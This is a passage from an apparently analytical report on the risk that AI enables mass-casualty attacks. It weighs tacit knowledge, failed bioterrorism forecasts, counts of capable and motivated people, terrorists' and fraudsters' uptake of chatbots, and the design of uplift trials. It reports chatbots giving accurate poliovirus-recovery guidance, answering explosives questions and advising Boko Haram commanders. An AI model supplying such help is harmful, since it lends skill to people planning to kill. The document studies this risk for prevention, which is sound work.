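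The comparison with a terrorist group is imperfect because Soviet factories were producing weapons for war, and some of their difficulties came from working on an industrial scale. A group planning a small attack could avoid those difficulties, but it would also have fewer specialists and could not call in the designers.

### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

Roger Brent, a biologist, and Greg McKelvey, a researcher at RAND, dispute the premise in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, explains that they treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate. Once somebody puts it into words, it is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey therefore break a technical project into "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and ask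 whether a language model can describe each one.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who bombed government buildings in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he learned to make explosives from the internet, solved unexpected problems and kept notes. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and report that each gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center likewise think that AI can substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

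Breivik is a good counterexample to the claim that only trained people can complete a long technical project. He is a weaker one for biology, because he did chemistry, where Danzig said people can follow recipes. His manifesto also recommended anthrax, but Bleek reports no evidence that Breivik ever obtained it. His case shows that an amateur can complete a project like his, but not how often amateurs do, because nobody knows how many others with similar instructions gave up or were caught.

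The poliovirus dialogues test only whether the instructions are accurate, not whether a beginner could carry them out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners could not recognise a critical error in a chatbot's advice, and that even perfect instructions would not give them laboratory skills or the ability to adapt to local conditions. She thinks that analysts who define tacit knowledge as tips not yet written down leave out most of it.

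Some people with laboratory experience think the barrier is overstated. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on Olvera's essay that most of the tasks she describes need only basic coordination and first-year university chemistry. The reader called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" and pointed to the Rajneeshees as a more methodical group.

Much of this dispute depends on how much of their skill experts could explain if asked. A chatbot can respond to a description of what went wrong, unlike the Soviet protocols. The scientists who visited Stepnogorsk presumably answered questions and also demonstrated techniques, but the historical accounts do not separate the two. AI might replace much of the visit if most of the benefit came from the answers, but it would replace little if the demonstrations mattered more. Laboratory trials with beginners can test this directly, which is not possible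 with the historical record.

### Earlier forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism

The subway attack and the anthrax letters led many officials and scholars to expect something worse. The best-known forecast came in December 2008 from a commission set up by the US Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. *World at Risk*, its report, warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. It repeated the forecast a year later (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

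The predicted attack did not happen. The forecast's wording leaves some room for argument, because American law counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and prosecutors used that law against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber in 2013. But testimony to the House Armed Services Committee about the report, published by the Belfer Center, described the forecast as one of "a successful terrorist nuclear or biological attack", and terrorists carried out no large-scale attack of that kind.

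At an event covered in GW Today's *Former Senators Warn of Biological Weapon Attack*, Graham said, "We've made progress, but our adversaries have made more." If he was right, the "unless" clause in the commission's forecast had not been met at that point, and the attack should have remained likely. That makes it harder to defend the forecast by saying that its warning worked.

In 2002, the astronomer Martin Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Pinker argued that extreme, specific events that have never happened are unlikely, and that few people want senseless destruction and even fewer of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees replied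 that rare disasters dominate the total risk, so a long run of good years can create false confidence.

Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, but Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. He would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 both men agreed that the evidence was too unclear to settle the bet. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they decided in 2022 that Rees would win if two of eleven named public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) writes in *Betting men* that they took this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus resolved the question as "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

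He did not claim that this settled the science. Pinker told Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence, though Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had no new evidence and still considered both origins plausible. In *COVID's origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group say that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, though they are not certain.

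The dispute over the virus's origin has little bearing on deliberate misuse, because hardly anyone argues that somebody released the virus on purpose. A laboratory accident would have proved Rees right about error but not about terrorism. No act of bioterrorism came close to causing a million casualties in the period he chose.

### What the failed forecasts license

The two failed forecasts are weaker evidence against such predictions than they seem. If the commission and Rees each gave their event a probability of just over 50%, and the forecasts were independent, there was nearly a 25% chance that neither event would happen, even if those probabilities were right. Leitenberg also recalls several public figures and political scientists who expected a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years of 2001. Many of them made similar assumptions in the same fearful period, so counting their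 failures as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

Leitenberg criticised the official risk assessments for assuming that attackers would have a high-quality weapon. Government modellers ran millions of simulations of how an agent would spread under different weather conditions, but did not ask who could make the weapon. Anyone who treats a chatbot's list of ingredients as a weapon also ignores the work of making one. The past failures are good reason to distrust forecasts that leave out this work, and to start from a low estimate of its likelihood when someone gives a new date for a mass-casualty attack.

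Past attacks are poor grounds for saying that the steps in making these weapons will stay hard. Pinker's argument from precedent holds in most years, but it would have applied equally well in the year before any unprecedented event. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a better argument for continuity, which is that people have claimed since the 1980s that technologies from DNA synthesis to the gene-editing tool CRISPR would let unskilled people make biological weapons, yet the work still requires tacit knowledge. AI may be different, because those technologies made particular tasks easier but couldn't suggest why an experiment had failed from a beginner's description of it. People who make that case still have to show that AI improves results in the laboratory.

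### Few cases, hidden failures and scarce experts

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological agents through the air, or to make anthrax weapons at all: Aum's programme and the 2001 letters. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially when one involved a cult as unusual as Aum.

The record also leaves out attempts that nobody discovered. Investigators learned about Aum's biological attacks because the sarin attack led to arrests. If the cult had disbanded in 1994, they might never have found out. If other groups failed without being discovered, more people have tried than the record suggests, and the practical steps stopped more of them. That would weaken the explanation that few people attempt such attacks and strengthen the explanation that the practical steps are the bottleneck.

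These cases differ from the present mainly in that expert help was scarce. Al-Qaeda entrusted its biological work to a man with a bachelor's degree whose experience was in routine blood and urine tests. It also paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment and obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. Groups like these had to find and recruit a specialist, then trust them not to talk. A chatbot makes advice available without any of that, so the past probably understates what a determined group could now learn. However, advice would not have given al-Qaeda the strain it needed to make a weapon.

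## Estimates of how many people have both the motive and the means

The few-attackers explanation depends on how many people have both the motive and the means. Al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons but struggled to find a competent biologist, and many thousands of competent biologists have never tried to kill anyone. Researchers have tried to count the people who could make a dangerous virus and, with much less data, the people who would want to.

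### Two counts of capable Americans

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, the genetic instructions from which a laboratory can build a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70.

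Sharkey started with about 100,000 people in university biology departments, including 40,000 faculty and 60,000 doctoral students. He assumed that about 75% have the basic skills for working with DNA, that 20–30% have access to the right equipment, and that about a third of those with both could work out the method from published papers. These figures give 5,000 to 7,500 people, slightly below the range he gave. He thought adding the private sector could make the total 1.5 to 3 times higher.

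Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, because he included technicians and people with doctorates who work in industry. He assumed one in ten of them has the specialised knowledge to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, and one in ten laboratories has the right equipment. He assumed only one person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take. Together these assumptions leave one in 10,000 of the people he started with.

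Nearly all of the hundredfold gap comes from Montague's assumption about supervision, which Sharkey did not make. Without it, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. Montague was also stricter about knowledge and equipment, but his larger starting population roughly offsets this. Olvera says the two experts disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce a live virus and whether anyone would notice the work, but by their own figures, whether anyone would notice matters far more.

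Both men guessed these percentages. Montague's total may be too low because people who know the technique probably tend to work in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them did, his estimate would be 400 to 700. Righetti is also less confident that others would notice, and rates the difficulty of avoiding detection as low to medium. His model implies that about 20,000 people with doctorates worldwide could make such a virus and get past the practical obstacles. He assumes that the world has 3.5 times as many relevant people as the United States, so roughly 6,000 of the 20,000 would be in the United States, which is at the bottom of Sharkey's range. But he adds about 70,000 people worldwide without doctorates, a group that neither Sharkey nor Montague set out to count.

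Other published figures are closer to Sharkey's than to Montague's. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody yet knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released, so the technique alone is not enough to cause one. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, projected that tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the necessary information within a decade.

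How many people have both the motive and the means is still an open question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters a series of questions to help estimate how many people outside government could cause a pandemic. Montague (2023) offered a theoretical model in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* because empirical data on these capabilities did not exist.

### Why most attackers would choose something else

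Even people who can make a pathogen usually have little reason to use one. Olvera argues that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot control when a contagious virus spreads or aim it at an enemy, and vaccinating their own side beforehand would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI also makes those attacks easier to plan, so in her view it has not yet given attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

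The behaviour of terrorist groups mostly fits this argument. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person and so are less likely to kill the group's own supporters. Neither group seems to have become more interested in biological weapons, even after Covid-19 showed what a pandemic could do.

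Olvera's argument is weaker for people acting alone, who have fewer allies to protect, and for anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately. It also assumes that attackers weigh drawbacks and benefits, although many terrorists are poor strategists. It does not explain the lack of other misuse catastrophes. A bomb that kills more than 50 people would count as one, and bombs suit terrorists' goals well.

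The record of trained biologists is further evidence that few people want to use these weapons. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. If American universities had awarded biology doctorates for the past 25 years at the current rate, which Transformer puts at nearly 10,000 a year, those graduates would by now have held their degrees for a total of about 3 million person-years. By the rule of three, no fatal attacks over that time means that the rate is probably below one per million person-years.

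Biologists' good record is reassuring about a few tens of thousands of experts. But if AI made the world's 20 million science graduates equally capable, a yearly rate of one fatal attack per million people would mean 20 attacks a year. The biologists' record is too short to rule out that rate.

### Counting people who want mass death

In 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres published 15 case studies of people who wanted, or nearly wanted, to destroy humanity. Some expected an apocalypse, some hated people, and some were radical environmentalists who would have welcomed a new human disease. Righetti thinks only about three of the 15 closely match someone who would try to start an epidemic.

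Because there were so few direct cases, Righetti also looked at other kinds of violence. For each kind, he divided the number of known cases by the number of people who could have committed them and by the number of years covered.

| Cases counted | Population | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 333,000 pilots | 1 in 3 million |
| 845 mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 1 in 12 million |
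| 158 of those shootings, which took place in public | 250 million adults | 1 in 66 million |
| 13 attempts to get biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024, about half by graduates | 21 million science graduates | 1 in 100 million |
| 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 175 million adults | 1 in 400 million |
| About 2.5 cases of people who might have sought pandemic agents if they could, 1970–2024 | 21 million science graduates | 1 in 450 million |

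The last row comes from a database built by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who judged from each group's history whether it would have wanted a pandemic. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. Righetti thinks that trying to start an epidemic is at least ten times rarer than a mass shooting or a pilot's murder-suicide. This estimate is a judgement, and the shootings and crashes required far less preparation.

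He also used the size of online forums and the volume of internet searches to estimate that about 450,000 Americans might endorse views that could justify causing an epidemic. He then estimated how many would act, based on how often jihadists, far-right extremists and environmental activists turn their beliefs into crimes. The median result was one attempt every ten years by an American adult, or about a one in 2 billion chance per person per year. This estimate could be too high because some forum members are joking, or too low because many killers have no clear ideology.

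The appendix to Righetti's report averages the two approaches to get about one in a billion per person per year. The model in his main text uses one in 33 million for science graduates, which is thirty times higher. Part of the difference may be a mistake in the main text, which converts the plots against presidents to 32 in 400 million a year. The appendix gives one in 400 million, which follows from the numbers. If the model used the appendix's average of one in a billion, its estimate of the risk from science graduates would be thirty times lower.

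An error in the other direction could be just as large, because public records leave out many attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use ricin is more than ten a year, over thirty times the rate of publicly known incidents.

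The rates also change over time. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change. He thinks killers copy one another. If so, a single well-publicised biological attack could make the past rate a poor guide to the future rate.

### Could AI join skill to malice?

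Amodei's main reply to the few-attackers explanation is that skill and malice seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the discipline and skill to do it. He fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner a virologist's abilities.

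One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei answers that only capable people succeed at difficult attacks, even if most people who want to attack are less capable. He expects that if these attacks became easy, many less capable people would begin to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings.

In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith imagines an extreme case, set in 2029, in which a bright 16-year-old humiliated by a romantic rejection asks an AI model without safeguards to help him destroy humanity. The model arranges nearly everything. Smith puts the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation at about 10%, "off the top of my head". He considers the fact that nobody has done it yet a bad reason for staying calm.

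Smith is right that the past is weak evidence of what angry teenagers would do with this ability, because none of them has had it. But his conclusion depends on assuming that AI removes almost every practical obstacle, so that a teenager needs no laboratory skill and very little patience. If the project still took months, most people like this teenager would probably give up. Righetti estimates that only about a third of those who spent a month on such an attack would continue for even three months.

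Amodei calls the gap between what AI makes possible and what bad actors would do "the best objection" to his view. A biological attack could infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and may demand more patience than they have. He still considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and the hijackers of September 2001 showed that ideological terrorists will spend a long time preparing. He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as many people could carry one out, but he sees a serious risk if millions of people have that ability for a few years.

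His argument shows that the few-attackers explanation can mean either that very few people of any kind want mass death or that most of the people who want it lack the skill. In the second case, the lack of skill has kept attackers few, and AI that supplied the skill would increase their number.

In Righetti's model, the chance that somebody with the ability to succeed makes a serious attempt is about 1% a year. If AI gave that ability to all 220 million people in the model and left their motives unchanged, the rates in his main text would imply between two and three serious attempts a year. The appendix's rate of one in a billion would imply one every four or five years. Even at that lower rate, the rarity of motive would no longer explain a long period without attempts.

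A chatbot's advice alone could not give everyone that ability. If AI supplied all the missing knowledge in Montague's estimate, his 40 to 70 people would become 400 to 700, because the rest would still lack equipment or privacy. Sharkey's 6,000 to 10,000 would become 20,000 to 30,000. But both men counted only people who already work in biology. Amodei and Smith are worried about everyone else, and whether an outsider with AI could set up a laboratory and do the work.

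### What data on motives could settle

The most useful number would be the share of people already willing to kill strangers who would choose a pathogen if it were easy, but nobody has measured it. The table's 158 public mass shootings in the United States come to almost four a year. If one in 100 such killers would switch to a pathogen, there would be an attempt about every 27 years, or every two or three years if one in ten would.

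Investigators could use the diaries, messages and interviews of people who committed or planned mass killings to learn whether they considered using disease. If most never considered it, or disliked the idea, then lack of motive would offer some protection even if AI became much better. If many looked into it and gave up because it was too hard, Amodei's fear would be better founded. Researchers would also need to know how educated these people were to test whether skill and malice are negatively correlated. The attackers' education is unknown in about half the cases in the database from which the 13 biological cases were drawn.

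Much of the missing evidence is probably in police and intelligence files. American state and local police have no duty to report every ideological plot they stop, and some agencies keep cases secret. According to Transformer, Anthropic has said restrictions on information limit its understanding of who might attack. Righetti doubts that further research will narrow his range for motive much, but thinks government agencies with private information could do better.

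## Field studies of how terrorists and criminals take up new technology

People with the motive and means to cause a catastrophe may still take years to start using AI. If violent groups usually take a decade to adopt a new technology, nobody should have expected an AI-assisted catastrophe by 2026, and the lack of one since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't be used to predict the 2030s. If they take only months, there must be another reason why no catastrophe has occurred.

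### Dynamite and small drones

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* lists it among the inventions that helped give rise to modern terrorism, but the terrorism came years later. By 1879, Russian revolutionaries were laying dynamite under the tsar's railway lines, and in February 1880 they set off a charge in the Winter Palace that killed eleven people.

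Small drones spread faster. The Chinese company DJI launched its first Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone for hobbyists, in January 2013. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within months the group was routinely dropping grenades from the air. Its West African branch took years longer to arm its drones. According to Acts Social's *Digital Shadows*, the branch had used drones only for surveillance and reconnaissance before it attacked a Nigerian army base with four that carried grenades.

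Two examples can't establish a typical delay, especially since both technologies are famous because violent groups adopted them. The start date is also partly a matter of choice. Counting from 2010, when hobbyists could buy a simpler camera drone, would make the drone delay six years instead of under four.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies how violent groups use technology, has proposed that they are drawn to technology that is cheap, simple to use, easy to hide, effective, mature and on sale to the public, among other features. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* points out that nobody has tested this list against data. Chatbots have most of the features, since they are free or nearly free and need no smuggling or assembly. The main exception is access. In Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13% of people were online in 2025. If the list is right, chatbots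 should spread among violent groups faster than dynamite did, at least where there is an internet connection.

### Why groups keep to what works

In their CSIS study, Byman and Subrahmanian give several reasons to expect terrorists to adopt new technology slowly. Terrorist groups work under pressure with little time or money, and a new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes both and embarrasses the group. Testing a new design also gives the authorities more chances to notice, and a mistake can expose a whole network. Most members are not scientists or engineers, and the old methods still kill people and attract publicity.

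Even the most innovative attacks have mostly reused familiar methods and devices. The September 2001 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a cheap Swiss timer made to remind drivers that their parking was about to run out.

Byman and Subrahmanian report that guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, which supports their claim that terrorists keep to proven weapons. The figure is much weaker evidence that terrorists are slow to use AI, because an attacker can ask a chatbot about a gun or a bomb. A database that records only the weapon would show no change even if every attacker had planned with ChatGPT.

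Their reasons also apply better to weapons than to chatbots. A bad answer does a group little harm if somebody checks it before acting on it, and asking a question requires no workshop. Using a chatbot can still expose the group, because the company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation and report it.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The best evidence against a long delay comes from northeast Nigeria. In July 2026, the same month as the CSIS study, Juelich published her research on Boko Haram through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both of the group's rival factions, one of which is the West African branch of Islamic State. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists,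 the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри*. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that it took a lot of trust to get people to talk (republished by Modern Ghana as *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*).

Her interviewees said that the group began using chatbots in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They named six systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Islamic State had sent trainers, laptops and paid subscriptions. One session gathered 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions then set up AI teams. These had five to 20 members, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, though one former commander described a team of 23. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions up to the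 team, which sent back answers.

This organisation removed much of the expense and effort that are supposed to slow terrorists down. A local commander did not have to pay for a subscription or learn by trial and error what a chatbot was good for, because a larger network had already done both. Juelich thinks that AI skills are spreading by the same routes as earlier knowledge of weapons and drones. She guesses from how the network operates that Islamic State has probably trained its other branches too, but she interviewed nobody from those branches.

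The former members said that AI helped them identify and maintain captured weapons, make bombs more powerful, ride motorcycles across the trenches around army bases and work out why attacks had failed. Juelich told Al Jazeera that about ten of the 27 spoke of using it for explosives. The Greek site Enikos summarised Al Jazeera's investigation in *«Ρώτα το Grok»*. One man said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on a mission and lost 60, and had since learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough.

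It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from AI. The former members' recollections do not show that the chatbots' answers were correct or that every attempt to use them worked. Foreign jihadists were visiting the camps at the same time and may have taught tactics as well as prompting. A commander who had just lost 60 men might also have decided to send fewer without a chatbot's advice. Some of the former members were in awe of the technology, and one told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything." Such enthusiasm is poor evidence that the answers were accurate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not say whether they had found and closed the group's accounts, so outsiders cannot check these recollections against records of the conversations.

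Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. In a passage of her report that ASIS International quotes, she goes further, describing several improvements, from recruitment to buying drone parts, that together allowed attacks no single improvement would have allowed. That could be true, but interviews alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of better drones and outside help.

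These weaknesses matter less for timing. People can misjudge whether a chatbot made their bombs better, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether their group had an AI team, who trained it and roughly when. Members of two hostile factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts. Accounts from 27 people are enough to show that at least one group adopted chatbots within about a year, but they cannot show how common such use is among terrorists, because commanders and specialists would have seen far more of it than other fighters.

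### Why earlier researchers saw little

Before these interviews, most researchers thought jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, likewise found that terrorists' efforts to use AI had been limited in scale and had little impact. CSIS repeats that article's criticism that many claims about AI and terrorism come from worst-case speculation, so the two sources are not fully independent.

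Researchers had mostly studied what extremists leave online. That method finds propaganda well, because people make it to be seen, but it is bad at finding a team in a Nigerian camp that answers commanders' questions. Some practical use of AI is still visible online. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, told DW they had seen extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

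Other groups may behave differently. Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, finds the CSIS argument convincing but adds that the two organisations think about AI differently. Juelich reports that the Houthis in Yemen used Anthropic's coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket. They run much of the country, so they have engineers and time to experiment, which a cell hiding from the authorities lacks.

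### People who act alone

Lone attackers have no foreign trainers, but they can take up a new tool without having to persuade a leader. The researchers Broekaert and Webber keep a database of terrorist plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning, and found a notable rise in 2025. Their article in Small Wars Journal describes people using chatbots to learn about explosives and how to avoid detection, to visualize the planned attack, and to refine their tactics. Public use of chatbots was also growing quickly that year, and police who search a suspect's phone now know to look for evidence of chatbot use. Some of the rise would therefore have happened even if AI had given attackers no particular advantage.

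Police and court records show what chatbots contributed in a few cases. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier killed himself in a Tesla pickup that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful use. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with sending him the main ingredient, so he still needed human help.

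The Red Fort explosion in Delhi is a more serious case, because an organised group was behind it. India's National Investigation Agency filed its charge sheet in May 2026. CSIS reports that, according to the charge sheet, the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket and in what proportions to mix the ingredients. The explosion came from a car, however, so this is evidence that the group used a chatbot in its weapons work, but it leaves open whether the chatbot helped with the bomb that went off. Because the suspect is said to have used both YouTube and ChatGPT, it is also impossible to tell which of them taught the suspect anything.

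The public records do not establish that the attacker in any of these cases learned something from AI that a search engine could not have provided. That comparison may be too narrow, though. Juelich told AFP that jihadists already had the internet and experienced commanders, but that they could now ask specific questions and get step-by-step instructions (eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* concludes that the recent cases show gains in efficiency but no new abilities, and notes that chatbots' invented answers may cause trouble for terrorists too.

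AI could also help attackers by reducing their need to contact other people. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a March 2026 report from GovAI that Righetti co-wrote, finds that the police foil a large share of bomb plots. Some plotters get advice online from more experienced terrorists, and each contact gives an informer or an intelligence agency a chance to find them. A plotter who asks a chatbot instead avoids that risk but leaves a record with a company. It is unknown which effect is larger. Even if the company notices a dangerous user, the attack may still happen, as it did at Tumbler Ridge.

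AI may also have contributed in ways other than providing information. On Christmas Day 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Chail took up the technology very early, but he used it for company, and he armed himself with a type of weapon that is centuries old.

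### What criminals write on their forums

Criminals have more reason than terrorists to try new tools. They commit crimes for money, a failed fraud seldom kills anyone, and they can try again the next day. They also discuss their work on forums that researchers can read.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examines Dread, a dark-web forum, and divides the fraud discussed there into six stages, from building capability to extracting money. Members discussing capability and technique were using AI-related words before ChatGPT's release. The late stages, execution and extraction, contained no mention of AI in the 58 months before the release. The first mentions in these stages came 18 and 27 months after it, in about May 2024 and February 2025. Only eight of the more than 1,000 events in the two stages mentioned AI.

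Attention to posts about AI also differed by stage. In the capability stage, where most of the AI discussion took place, these posts drew about as much response as other posts, which suggests that members had come to see AI as routine. In the acquisition stage, where AI was still rare, posts about it attracted noticeably more interest. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common claim that generative AI lowers barriers throughout cybercrime.

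The long gap in the late stages may exist because chatbots have little to offer there, rather than because fraudsters are slow. Getting stolen money out depends on things such as bank accounts and people willing to move cash. If chatbots can't help much with these, adoption will not rise much with time. Forum posts may also be a poor guide to actual use, since someone with a profitable new method has good reason to keep quiet about it, while beginners may post at length about tools they never use.

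*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) covers a wider range of forums, including some about stolen accounts, cheating at video games and romance scams. It searches posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI) to learn whether members are adopting the tools and what they think of them. This method can track changes in a large community over time, but it is less suited to finding the small, disciplined groups that might cause a billion dollars of damage, since they have little need to ask strangers for advice.

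Evidence from outside the forums also suggests that adoption is at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, finds that criminal groups actively use general-purpose AI and that its largest role so far is scaling up attack preparation. The report also states that AI does not yet carry out cyberattacks fully by itself, but AI-run intrusions later in 2026 make that statement look dated.

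### New tools for old methods

People start using chatbots quickly if they have an internet connection and someone to show them how. Boko Haram took months to start, and some fraudsters were interested before ChatGPT existed. Such a short delay explains little of why no catastrophes have occurred. If violent groups needed a full year after GPT-4 to begin, the period in which they could have used AI shrinks from 3.7 years to 2.7, and the upper bound from the rule of three rises from about 0.8 catastrophes a year to 1.1.

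Changing the kind of attack takes much longer, if it happens at all. Boko Haram used a new technology to improve its bombs, motorcycle raids and drone attacks, all methods it already knew or was learning from others. The interviews include no reports of attempts at a chemical or biological weapon. Graig Klein of Leiden University, who also studies jihadists' use of AI, told France 24 that AI was more likely to make groups better at what they do than to produce new types of attack. The second half of the slow-adoption explanation, that people keep to methods they know, has therefore held up far better than the first.

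A group that sticks to bombs might be waiting for a deadlier weapon to become reliable, or it might never want to cause a plague, as the few-attackers explanation suggests. These two kinds of group are hard to tell apart now because only the first would change its behaviour as AI improved. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons. They were former members, and being open to using a weapon is very different from having a programme to build one, but their answers make it harder to assume that the whole group would never want such weapons.

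More effective routine violence could lead to a misuse catastrophe, because the threshold for deaths is low. Boko Haram has passed it many times without AI. In September 2024, suspected members killed more than 80 villagers at Mafa in northeastern Nigeria, using guns and motorcycles. Nobody has reported that AI played a part, and such a massacre doesn't require it. But interviewees said that AI teams were advising commanders that year, and outsiders would have had no way of knowing if a team had helped plan the attack. If AI had helped, the attack might count as a misuse catastrophe even if the marginal risk from AI was close to zero.

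The gains Boko Haram described are weak evidence that it is getting closer to causing a pandemic, because skill at planning raids does not give anyone a virus or a laboratory. Juelich argues that small gains can build up until they unlock new abilities, and her example is the AI advice that helped the group learn to arm drones. Small gains could plausibly lead from one conventional weapon to the next, but the step to biological weapons is much larger. Aum Shinrikyo failed to make that step despite its money and years of effort.

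The interviews give reason to doubt that slow adoption will protect anyone from future models. Boko Haram's AI teams already have accounts, trained staff and commanders who bring them problems. If a later system could guide them through something much deadlier, they could use it the day it was released.

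## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Former Boko Haram members believed that AI had improved their attacks, but nobody knows how the group would have done without it. In uplift trials, researchers can make that comparison by giving AI to some volunteers and not to others, then measuring how well each group performs tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. These trials bear mainly on the bottleneck and not-yet explanations, because they measure how much AI helps people once they are using it.

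### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If volunteers could choose, the most motivated might all choose AI and do better only because they were more motivated. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be.

The control group has the internet, so that the trial measures the marginal risk of AI and not the value of information in general.

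Researchers also state in advance which result will decide the question, so that they can't later pick the most striking one. Graders should be blinded, meaning that they don't know who had AI, because their expectations could affect the scores. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, though, and those without one may try less hard.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they test planning or laboratory skills instead. In a planning trial, participants write out how they would carry out an attack, and experts judge whether the plan would work. In a laboratory trial, participants practise the techniques on harmless materials. Planning trials are cheaper, but a participant can get a high score for a plan without being able to carry out any of it.

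### Two planning trials from January 2024

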